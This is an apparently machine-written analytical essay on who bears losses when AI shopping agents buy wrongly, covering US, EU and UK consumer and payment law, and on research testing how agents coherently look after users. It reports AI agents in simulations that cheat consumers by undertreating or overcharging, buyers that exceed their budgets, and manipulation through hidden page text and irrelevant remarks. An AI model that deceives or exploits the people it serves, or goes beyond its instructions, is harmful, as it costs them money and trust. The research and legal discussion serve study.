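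## Who is protected when an AI agent does the buying

A company can sign contracts and sue a supplier that cheats it even if its board votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the law treats the company as a person. An AI agent, software that can carry out a task such as finding and buying a product, is not a legal person, so someone else bears the loss when it buys the wrong thing. Consumer law protects the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, but most of its rules were written when people did their own buying.

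In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) argues that EU law assumes, often implicitly, that the buyer is human. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. The paper quotes a forecast that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030.

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to book a nonstop flight to Lisbon for no more than $400. A travel site offers a $390 flight with a nine-hour stop in Madrid. Anyone looking at the page can see the stop, but text that only software reads labels the flight as nonstop. The assistant books it. The traveller notices the next day, buys the right flight elsewhere, and wants the $390 back. This is ordinary exploitation. The traveller knew exactly what they wanted, so more consistent preferences would not have helped.

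### A contract that nobody read

In the United States, the traveller has probably made a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of the programs' actions or read the terms. The act treats the program as its user's tool, so the traveller can't get out of the contract just because they never saw the flight.

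A federal appeals court took a similar view of a shopping agent in the summer of 2026. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Comet, an agent made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court lifted the injunction, holding on the evidence so far that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The case concerned an anti-hacking law, not contracts, but the same reasoning makes it harder for users to disown what the agent buys.

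Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, someone who types 11 tickets instead of 1 can cancel if the site charges them at once, because the site's program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must notify the seller promptly and return whatever they received, and they can't have benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this right in their terms, but they can avoid it by showing customers a page where they can check the order.

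This rule covers errors by individuals, but in the example the assistant made the error. The drafters' official comments treat a program's mistake as a system error, which generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. That law often lets a party cancel if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The hidden label should therefore help the traveller, but they would have to discover text that people can't see, prove it misled the assistant, and go to court over $390. If the page wasn't deceptive and the assistant simply misread it, the traveller would normally have no claim against the seller.

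In the EU, it is less certain whether contracts made by AI agents are even valid and enforceable. Busch counts the lack of clear rules on this among the most urgent gaps in the law.

### A page that deceives only software

The EU's rules on misleading sales practices generally depend on whether a practice is likely to deceive an average consumer. The travel site could argue that its page deceived no consumer, since anyone who looked at it would have seen the stop in Madrid. The traveller could reply that the page deceived them through the tool they were using. The EU has well-developed rules against dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, but Busch finds no provision that protects agents themselves from manipulation.

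Agents may need less protection from the old tricks. Busch presumes that they are immune to messages that shame customers for declining an offer, and thinks that they may resist countdown timers better than people do, but calls this benefit plausible and unproven. They can also compare long lists of contract terms that would overwhelm a human reader. But they are open to tricks that have no effect on people, such as tiny changes to an image that alter what the software recognises in it, or hidden commands that make it transfer money. (Experiments have measured how often agents fall for manipulation.)

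British guidance is clearer about businesses that use agents of their own. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if they bought the agent from another company. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

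If the travel site's own chatbot had told the traveller that the flight was nonstop, the site would therefore be responsible for that statement. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about claiming a reduced fare following a death in the family. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

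The guidance also affects the company that supplies the traveller's assistant. One of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and then recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should match what the customer asked for, and the business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched and any links with suppliers. A company whose assistant often booked flights with stops for people who wanted none would fall short of this guidance. It is less clear that a company that had tested and monitored its assistant properly would owe anything for one wrong booking after a seller's trick.

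According to research the CMA published alongside the guidance, agents' autonomy heightens several risks to consumers, including dark patterns (reported in Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, 2026). The guidance is not law, but it indicates how the CMA will enforce the law. Businesses should not expect leniency on the grounds that their agent acted alone or was hard to understand. On 30 October 2026 the CMA and Britain's regulators for finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents.

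### Consent to pay and the right to cancel

Before an online purchase becomes binding in the EU, the seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button. A consumer who wasn't asked properly isn't bound. Busch considers it unsettled whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for its user.

Either answer causes problems. If only a human can acknowledge the obligation, the traveller owes nothing for the Lisbon flight. But neither would any other customer whose agent pressed the button, including one who asked for exactly that flight and later changed their mind. An honest seller may be unable to tell whether a human or an agent pressed it. If the agent's click counts, the traveller has consented to pay for a flight they never saw.

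Many agents won't use buttons, because they exchange data directly with the seller's computers. Busch thinks rules about buttons will then be impossible to follow, and suggests translating them into the standards that agents use to communicate. For example, the EU's withdrawal button could have an equivalent that software can operate.

For goods, the right of withdrawal is probably the best protection against an assistant's mistakes. If the traveller had asked for headphones and received the wrong pair, they could have sent them back without showing who was to blame. But the EU's withdrawal right does not cover passenger transport. In the United States, airlines that take payment immediately must let customers cancel without charge within 24 hours of booking if the flight is at least a week away. That rule doesn't bind travel sites, so the traveller has to rely on the site's policy.

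### When an assistant exceeds its instructions

If the traveller can't get a refund from the seller or by using a right to cancel, they may turn to their bank. American law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments, so it matters whether a payment counts as unauthorised when the assistant had permission to buy a flight but not this one.

When an AI assistant makes a debit card payment or bank transfer that the customer didn't want, the bank usually doesn't have to refund it. Under the federal regulation on electronic payments, a transfer isn't unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given, and makes the customer fully liable. The regulation is written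 for people and organisations, so it isn't obvious how it applies to software. But if the assistant is only the customer's tool, as it is under the rules on electronic contracts, then the customer made the payment, and the bank probably owes no refund in that case either.

Credit card law leads to a similar result. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent about $5,300. The court held that this was not unauthorised use, because the cardholder had voluntarily let him use the card. A court that followed this reasoning would be unlikely to help the traveller, whose assistant, unlike the associate, kept to the spending limit.

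The traveller's protection depends on whether the hidden text causes a bad purchase or a theft. If it makes the assistant give the card number to a thief, the $50 limit on the cardholder's liability applies because the thief never had permission to use the card.

A chargeback is more promising for a flight that didn't match its description, but the travel site can show that both the visible page and the booking confirmation mention Madrid. In Britain, a credit card issuer shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The issuer could therefore bear the loss there if the hidden label counts as a misrepresentation to the traveller.

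Card networks have responded largely by identifying agents and recording what users allow them to do. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that give an agent its own payment credential, linked to the user's card and subject to limits the user sets. Google's protocol for agent payments adds signed records of the user's instructions. These records could show that the traveller asked for a nonstop flight, but they don't determine who pays if the assistant books something else. Banks have an obvious argument against paying, since refunding every wrong purchase would mean insuring software they didn't build or choose.

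Agents may also move payments away from cards. An agent that looks for the lowest fees might pay in cryptocurrency or through another new system, saving its user a little on each purchase. But such systems may not offer chargebacks, and American payment law may not cover some cryptocurrency transfers. In that case, the user would lose the best chance of recovering the $390 in order to save a dollar in fees.

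### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would address some of these problems. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

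Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act contains the main rules on agents. It covers businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts without human intervention, whether the software is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. According to Dolejš's Czech report on the proposal, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the article may also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, and it applies even if the user approves every purchase.

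On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract that the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price;
- let the agent buy without confirmation.

The consumer could change this choice at any time, and the business would send them a lasting record of it. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show the consumer the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Legal 500 reports that, according to the proposal's introductory notes, consumers keep their rights even if they let the agent act entirely alone.

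These settings would protect the traveller only in some cases. A rule to confirm anything above $400 would let the $390 flight through. Confirming every contract would help if the assistant showed the seller's own description, including the stop in Madrid. But if the assistant wrote a summary based on the false label, the traveller would approve the wrong flight, and the seller could then argue that the traveller had personally agreed to that flight.

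The proposal is stricter when the assistant's provider has a conflict of interest involving the seller, such as receiving a payment for proposing a contract. The assistant must then disclose the conflict and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting the user chose. An assistant funded by subscriptions could buy flights on its own, but one that earned a commission from the travel site would have to ask each time. This rule resembles a fiduciary's duty of loyalty and gives providers a reason to charge users instead of sellers.

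Busch had called for further safeguards, such as compulsory human confirmation of purchases above a certain value, but the proposal mostly leaves such limits to the user. Financial services fall outside Article 26, so these settings would not apply to an assistant that moved a frightened investor's savings out of shares and back again. A separate article relaxes the duty to provide information when both buyer and seller use automated systems.

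The proposal doesn't clearly close the gap that Busch describes. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The traveller has a good argument under the second part, because the hidden label changed what they bought. But the travel site could reply that its page would not have misled any consumer who read it, and a court would have to decide whether deceiving the software is enough. Explicit protection for agents would remove the doubt. Article 26 regulates how providers offer their assistants but does not divide the cost of a wrong purchase between the user, the seller and the provider.

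Even so, according to Dolejš, Busch considers the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal and thinks the disclosure duty should stop assistants from becoming double agents. Other lawyers are more cautious. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the Act would protect consumers well when agents act for them. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users. This objection could apply to the autonomy settings, since people who never read contract terms may not think hard about how much freedom to give an assistant.

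### Who is left with the loss

Current law mostly leaves the traveller to bear the $390 loss. The table shows who bears it for each cause, assuming the traveller paid by card and had no right to cancel.

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Seller's chatbot or visible page misdescribes the flight | Seller, if the user complains |
| Page misleads only software | User, unless they can prove the trick |
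| Assistant misreads an honest page | User, unless the developer offers a refund |
| Thief gets the card details from the assistant | Bank or the shop that accepted the card |
| User keeps changing their mind and the assistant pays $20 for each swap | User |

The last row shows the same problem the recruit had in the dean's office, and none of the rules above would get the money back. An assistant might help by refusing to keep swapping, but it would have to disobey its user.

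The developer bears little of the loss in any of these cases unless it has accepted more in its contract or broken a duty of its own. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will treat software as a product. They cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as the price of a useless ticket. Busch finds little else in EU consumer law that divides the risk of an agent's mistakes between its user, its provider and the seller.

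This gives developers a weak reason to prevent such losses. Like Britain's receiving banks before October 2024, developers are well placed to stop tricks such as the hidden label, but would save money by doing so only if the losses were driving customers away.

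## Experiments on AI agents under liability, reputation and manipulation

The traveller with the wrong ticket would need less legal protection if the assistant were harder to fool. Researchers have language models trade in simulated markets to test how well AI agents look after their users. AI companies have already replaced many of the models tested, and current ones may behave differently.

### A repair market run by GPT-5.1

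*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether rules that protect human customers also protect AI ones. It used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, to simulate a market for a credence good such as a car repair. Four copies of the model played experts and four played consumers.

Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 in imaginary money and fixes small problems. An expensive one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. Consumers gain $10 if the treatment works, but pay even if it doesn't. Experts post a price for each treatment in whole dollars, and each consumer then picks an expert or stays home and gets $1.60.

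In a free market, an expert can give either treatment and charge either price. Experts can therefore undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. If consumers can verify which treatment they received, experts cannot overcharge. Under liability, experts must fix the problem but may still overcharge.

Economic theory predicts that selfish experts in a free market would always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The treatment works half the time, so a visit is worth $5 minus that price to the consumer, and alert consumers would refuse to pay more than $3.

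With verifiable treatment, consumers can work out an expert's intentions from the prices. An expert who charges $3 and $7 makes a $1 profit either way and has no reason to lie, so they should win all the customers. Under liability, competition should bring the price of any repair down to $5, $1 above the average cost.

The table compares these predictions with results from 50 one-off markets under each rule, in which Erlei and Meub gave the experts no particular goal. The last row assumes that experts choose whichever treatment pays them most.

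| | Free market | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted prices (cheap, expensive) | Any, $3 | $3, $7 | Any, $5 |
| Predicted gain per consumer | $2 | $5 | $5 |
| GPT-5.1's average prices | $5, $8 | $4, $7 | $8, $8 |
| Consumers who hired an expert | None | All | All |
| Consumer's average gain at those prices | $1.60 from staying at home | About $1 | About $2 |

Liability made the market work, as it does with people. In the free market, consumers rightly chose not to hire experts, since paying $8 for the cheap treatment would have lost them $3 on average. Once experts were liable, every consumer hired one. Liability protected consumers from useless treatments but not from high prices. An average repair creates $6 of value, and at a price of $8 the experts kept about $4 of it.

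In the verifiable market, the AI consumers overlooked the experts' incentives. At prices of $4 and $7, an expert makes $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one, so consumers should expect the cheap one. They would have done better not hiring an expert, but all of them hired one.

When Erlei and Meub told the experts to care only about their own payoff, prices averaged $5 and $9. The expert earns $3 at either price, and an honest expert would have left consumers with a gain of $3, but no consumer hired an expert. This was the right decision, because the experts planned widespread cheating. Still, the consumers seem to have reacted to how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts. More consistent preferences would not have corrected that mistake.

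### Repeat customers

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. Prices fell, and in most markets nearly all consumers were soon hiring experts. In half of the markets, consumers could recognise an expert who had treated them before. They couldn't warn one another, so this reputation is closer to a customer's memory than to eBay's ratings. In theory, it should make no difference, because both sides know which round is the last.

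Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran almost the same experiment with people and published it in 2011. The table shows how often experts undertreated a big problem.

| | People | GPT-5.1 with no set goal | GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 73% | 100% | 2% |
| Free market with reputation | 64% | 87% | 5% |
| Verifiable treatment | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Verifiable treatment with reputation | 36% | 99% | 2% |

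Verifiable treatment and reputation together halved undertreatment by human experts. They barely reduced it among AI experts with no assigned goal, whose customers kept returning if the price was low enough. AI consumers also tended to choose the same experts. An expert with any customers had about three of the four consumers, compared with one or two in the human markets, so one dishonest expert could cheat most of them.

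The study also reports that reputation had large effects on consumers' income, but the direction differed with the experts' goals. In free markets with selfish experts, the four consumers together earned $160 over the 16 rounds without reputation and $55 with it. With experts who had no set goal, they earned $103 without reputation and $184 with it.

Luck may explain much of this. If experts undertreat every big problem, as the selfish ones did, a market can't earn more than $12 a round on average. Yet the selfish markets without reputation earned about $15, which suggests that their consumers happened to have unusually few big problems. Consumers in selfish markets paid about $4 a visit with or without reputation, so they could expect to gain about $1, less than if they had stayed at home.

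A one-sentence instruction to the experts reduced undertreatment more than either rule did. Experts hardly ever undertreated when told to care only about fairness or to maximise the total payoff of both sides. But in the free market, those told to maximise total payoff charged so little that they lost money, so a business would have no reason to give its agent that instruction. Fair experts did better financially where consumers could verify the treatment, earning slightly more there than experts with no set goal.

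### Human customers and AI experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put people in the same one-off market with AI experts. When experts were not liable, people were less willing to hire an AI, unless it had data from earlier human markets and consumers could verify its treatments. An AI of that kind set sensible prices and attracted more customers, then undertreated them on a large scale. Liability reduces the need for this distrust, because an expert who has to fix the problem, human or AI, can't undertreat.

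Erlei also let human experts delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. The two most popular goals by far were to maximise the total payoff of both sides and to maximise the expert's own. When consumers could see the goal, experts who had chosen a generous one took business from rivals who had chosen selfish goals or made their own decisions, and the market became much more efficient. This improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. Disclosure therefore did what AI consumers had failed to do by studying prices, though in practice it would work only if somebody checked that the disclosed goal was the real one.

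### Assistants that bargain badly

An AI buyer can also lose money to a seller who bargains better without lying. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, haggle over real cars, houses and electronics. All nine models are now old.

The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6% of the retail price, but when it was buying, the gap between the best and worst sellers was up to 14.9%. On a $20,000 car, a better buying assistant would save its user at most $520, while a better selling assistant could cost that user $2,980.

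Some buyers broke their instructions by spending more than their budget or more than the retail price. Buyers also settled sooner when their budget was large, even though they were supposed to get the lowest price they could. Someone who allows an assistant $24,000 for a $20,000 car may therefore pay more than someone who allows it $20,000.

That last mistake is a form of inconsistency, because the assistant's bargaining depends on a number that should matter only as a limit. But most of the gap between models comes from ordinary exploitation.

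### How sellers adapt to assistants

Sellers may change their prices once many of their customers have assistants. Huang and Xiao tested this in their car-rental simulation from October 2026 by giving assistants to half the renters. Qwen3.8-27B played the renters and their assistants, and Gemma-4-31B played the sellers. An assistant that could act for its user saved $13.70 a day while sellers kept their old terms, and $8.70 a day after they adapted.

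Sellers raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut the extra fees. Of the saving that remained, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 came from renters who, without help, would have failed to book a car and taken taxis instead.

Gabaix and Laibson's model of hidden fees implies that people without an assistant will pay for the savings of those who have one. Huang and Xiao forecast, based on the simulated agents' behavior in earlier tests, that such people would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In the simulation, sellers who dropped a fee dropped it for everyone, so the extra cost was only 38 cents a day, too little to distinguish from zero. Real markets could differ, because the simulated renters read the small print far more often than people do.

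Sellers could also make cancellation difficult, a common dark pattern. When they accepted cancellations only by phone, at most 13% of renters with an assistant cancelled in time, compared with 97% normally. The assistant failed because it couldn't make a phone call, not because it had been deceived or had inconsistent preferences. Few sellers in the simulation used this tactic, perhaps because customers preferred sellers with a badge for listing their charges openly and keeping cancellation easy. A rule like the EU's on withdrawal buttons would remove the need to call.

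### Agents that favour the top of the list

Several shopping agents have a weakness closer to inconsistent preferences. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. In another simulated market, agents were so inclined to accept the first offer that replying quickly helped sellers 10 to 30 times as much as offering good quality.

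An agent like this chooses whichever of two options comes first. Suppose a shop kept showing it the same two pairs of headphones in alternating order and charged $1 for each exchange. If the bias were strong enough to outweigh the dollar, the shop could use the agent as a money pump, charging it repeatedly to swap one pair for the other.

Affonso simulated a simpler way to profit from the bias. A platform decides to what extent sellers can pay for a higher position, and six sellers decide how aggressively to word their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds without communicating. The buyer is a formula that adds up quality, price and a bonus for things like a high position, a badge or persuasive wording.

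The buyer's gain (the quality of the product minus its price) fell by 37% when the platform and the sellers both learned, and by 27% when only the platform learned. It rose by almost 10% when only the sellers learned. In that case the platform still ranked products by quality and the best sellers could afford the most persuasive descriptions, so persuasion steered the buyer towards good products.

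In further runs, persuasive wording hurt the buyer only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment. When payment counted for two-thirds of the ranking, the wording still helped the buyer. In this model, requiring platforms to give quality some weight would protect buyers better than policing sellers' descriptions.

The size of the loss depends on the formula, which Affonso based on the biases of models that are now old. When Affonso removed the biases, the loss disappeared. The buyer also never improves, whereas a developer might fix an agent that kept buying whatever was at the top.

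### Goldstein's argument that language models are always exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks no amount of improvement would make language models fully coherent. His paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* explains that a language model works out how likely each possible next word is and uses those probabilities to choose its answer. Suppose a model has to choose between options A, B and C two at a time, and its answers reflect the following probabilities.

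| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

Rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and will pay a little for each swap. This resembles the company board's circular votes about its factory, with probabilities in place of directors' votes. Chatbots usually pick their answers partly at random, in which case two rankings are enough to produce an occasional cycle.

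Goldstein makes a similar argument about bets. If A and B can't both happen, a model might pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A happens and $40 for the same bet on B, then sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. It has paid $70 and received $30, and it owes on the third bet whatever it wins on the first two, so it loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Goldstein even suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that had turned against them.

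The cycle arises only for some probabilities, which weakens the argument. If a single ranking has more than a 50% chance, the option it prefers wins every comparison, and a model that gives its most probable answer will be consistent. Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme confidence, so models will usually spread their probabilities widely. This is plausible when a model predicts what people write, since people disagree, but a developer can also train a model to make particular choices reliably.

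A second reply, which Goldstein largely accepts, is that a model can be consistent within a single conversation. Because the conversation records that it has already paid to swap B for A and C for B, the model can refuse to pay to swap A for C. Goldstein compares this to a person who sticks to earlier choices against their current preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* disputes that this is a rational way to avoid the pump. Rational or not, the refusal protects the user's money. That protection ends with the conversation unless the agent keeps a record of its trades.

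A third reply is to look for coherence inside the model. Hofweber, Hase, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2024) propose a way to read a model's degrees of belief from its next-word probabilities. Goldstein answers that these beliefs could be perfectly coherent even if the model's choices were not. Only the choices matter to an exploiter, who trades on what the model says.

### Tests of coherence on models from 2026

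Recent tests confirm that models can be inconsistent, but the size of the problem varies widely. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each model for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate conversation. They calculated how much a trader betting against these answers could be sure of winning.

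In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to one range and a 38.33% chance to the next, but an 81.67% chance to the two together. A trader who bought bets on the separate ranges and sold an equal bet on the combined one would gain about 1.1% of the total stake whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed any bets, so these figures measure inconsistency, not actual losses.

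When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a share at once, the profit almost disappeared. This supports the reply that a model can be consistent within a single conversation. 95% of the model's answers were the same all five times, so its errors were not mainly due to random word choice.

Clashing preferences, which a money pump would need, are harder to find. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps against language models in 2025. But Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found few preference cycles when they asked 12 models to choose between investments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o scored 1, which means no cycles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.857.

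Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of investments in both orders and averaged the results before they looked for cycles. This measures a model's preferences well, but it also removes any cycles caused by the order, and a seller can choose the order. They found that order affected the models' choices, mostly between options that were nearly or exactly equal, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the first two.

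*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant intransitivity in every model it covers. This appears to conflict with the finding above, but the test is stricter. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it passes only if it chooses A over C at least 90% of the time. A model that chooses A over C only 70% of the time fails, although it still usually prefers A to C and gives a trader no dependable cycle to exploit. The study concludes that no single ranking with random errors can explain the models' choices, which fits Goldstein's picture of several rankings at once.

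An exploiter may also be able to make a model less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their questions, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. Some of these remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts much less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. If shopping agents react the same way, a seller could put a true but irrelevant remark on its page, and a law against deception might not cover it.

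## Whether protected AI agents would face less pressure toward coherence

A human shopper who loses money through inconsistency is also the person who would have to change. With an AI agent, the user usually bears the loss, but the developer decides how the agent behaves. Losses therefore create pressure toward coherence only if they affect what the developer does. For example, a developer that learns that an irrelevant remark can distort its shopping agent's judgement has to decide whether the fault is worth fixing.

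AI agents could face three kinds of selection. Training strengthens some behaviour and weakens the rest, the developer chooses which version to release, and customers choose among the agents on sale. An agent that owned property would also face a fourth kind, through its own gains and losses.

### Where losses could shape an agent

Suppose a shopping agent has circular preferences about headphones. It pays $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the pair it started with, leaving its user $60 poorer.

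Developers often train agents by letting them attempt a task many times and reinforcing whatever behavior earns a high score. If the score is the value of the purchase minus the money spent, the swaps lower it by $60. If it depends only on whether the user got headphones, the swaps don't affect it. Refunds from real shops change neither score when the agent trains in a simulated shop. But if the score depends on users' ratings, a user who got the $60 back may rate the agent well. A liability rule gives the developer a reason to count lost money in the score.

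Who pays for users' losses also matters when the developer chooses what to release. Suppose a new version finds better products than the old one but costs the average user $5 a year in pointless swaps. This fault costs the developer nothing if shops or banks refund the $5, but $5 million a year if the developer owes it to each of a million users.

Customers who notice that an agent wastes their money could abandon it, but refunds remove their reason to leave. Liability still creates pressure toward coherence through prices, because a developer that has to compensate its users must charge more than a rival whose agent acts consistently. Customers would then choose the more consistent agent because it is cheaper, even if they have never thought about coherence.

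An agent trading with its own money would have $60 less for its next purchase, and one that kept losing money would eventually have to stop trading. Agents own nothing today, so this kind of selection doesn't yet affect them. If they did own property, a refund or a rule that made the developer cover its agent's losses would keep a wasteful agent trading.

### How protection could leave agents inconsistent

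Consumer protection could weaken the pressure toward coherence if somebody other than the developer pays for refunds. Users who get their money back don't complain or lower their ratings, so the developer spends its budget on faults that customers do notice.

Future markets for agents may have more of this protection built in. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They want guardrails before trading begins, because agents can make thousands of decisions faster than any person could check them. Verifiable credentials would help agents decide whom to trust. A special currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could stop problems inside the market from spreading to the human economy.

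Tomašev and colleagues worry about crashes like the one in 2010, which many people blame on automated share trading, but the design they propose could also shelter inconsistent agents. An agent that traded in circles might lose only the special currency, and a market operator with a record of every trade could cancel a cycle as soon as the agent completed it. Some agents would probably be inconsistent, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents trained to imitate human decisions may also pick up human biases.

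Agents that trade quickly are harder to protect. An agent that loses one cent per cycle of trades and completes a thousand cycles a minute loses $600 an hour. A bank's 60-day window for reporting problems would be far too slow, so the protection would have to work automatically. Without such protection, fast trading would make inconsistency much more expensive for agents than it is for people.

### Why copying changes the calculation

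In the original example for the accounting formula, a protected but inconsistent agent still lost $100 a year, less than the $150 cost of becoming coherent. But a developer with a million copies of the same agent in use can pay for a fix once and apply it to every copy.

Suppose the fix costs $10 million, or $10 per copy. The remaining losses come to $100 million a year, so the fix is worth ten times its cost even if it lasts only a year. Protection would have to reduce the yearly loss per copy to below $10, or 2% of the original $500, before the fix stopped being worthwhile. For the person, reducing the loss to 30% of the original was enough.

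This argument only works if the $100 million loss matters to someone who can have the agent fixed. A million users who each lose $100 may not notice, and the developer saves nothing by helping them. Liability would make the developer pay for all of these losses. Current law mostly doesn't impose this liability, and a developer that expected it might limit each purchase to $50 instead of making the agent more consistent.

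Banks and insurers could also add up the losses. A bank that refunded customers would see the same agent in repeated claims and could charge more for its payments. An insurer could test the agent in advance by offering it thousands of trades and checking whether they led it back to where it started. The result would apply to every copy, at least until the next update. Discounts for coherence are impractical for human customers but might therefore work for AI agents, and refunds would then weaken the pressure toward coherence much less.

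Copying helps exploiters as well. Suppose it takes $50,000 of research to find a cycle that an agent reliably falls for. Nobody would spend that to take $100 from one person, but an exploiter who took $100 from each of 10,000 copies, 1% of a million, would bring in $1 million. The exploiter could buy access to the agent and search for the cycle in private, so the developer might have no warning before the losses began.

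Some inconsistency costs money even if nobody exploits it. Suppose an agent building a company's website has circular preferences among three databases. It converts the site from the first to the second, then to the third, then back to the first, and each conversion uses $200 of computing. No seller has deceived anyone, so nobody owes a refund. But a customer who pays for the computing will notice that the project costs $600 more than it should and never seems to finish. Consumer protection does little to reduce this pressure toward coherence, which should grow as companies give agents longer tasks.

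### Patches and goals

A developer facing these losses could choose a cheaper remedy than making the agent coherent. For, say, $200,000, it could add a rule that stops the agent from paying to get back anything it has just given up. This would end the headphone swaps but leave the agent's preferences circular.

A patch like this gives exploiters a reason to look for ways around it. The seller might offer the original headphones in another colour, which the rule would treat as a different product. The developer would keep patching, at $200,000 a time, if exploiters found one new trick a year. If they found one a week, patching would cost $10.4 million a year, more than the $10 million general fix.

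This supports Bales's weaker claim, that agents will avoid exploitation mainly in situations they often face or where somebody is likely to exploit them. He adds that developers improve a system inside a training environment, so it may come closest to maximising expected utility in situations that resemble its training. An agent trained on online shopping could be almost impossible to exploit in a shop but easy to exploit in a negotiation over office space.

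Even the general fix need not give an agent lasting goals of its own. If one user wants the cheapest flight and another wants the most comfortable, an agent that served both perfectly would choose A over B for one and B over A for the other. Customers and courts can judge whether an agent served one person's aims consistently through one job, but they have little reason to care whether its choices for a million people fit together, except in the sense that it always does what its user wants. Omohundro's forecast concerns machines that protect and pursue their own aims everywhere, and market pressure on assistants doesn't directly produce such machines.

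### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Researchers have begun to test whether models become more coherent as they improve. The results appear to conflict, partly because researchers mean different things by "coherent".

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. More capable models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than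 60% of the time.

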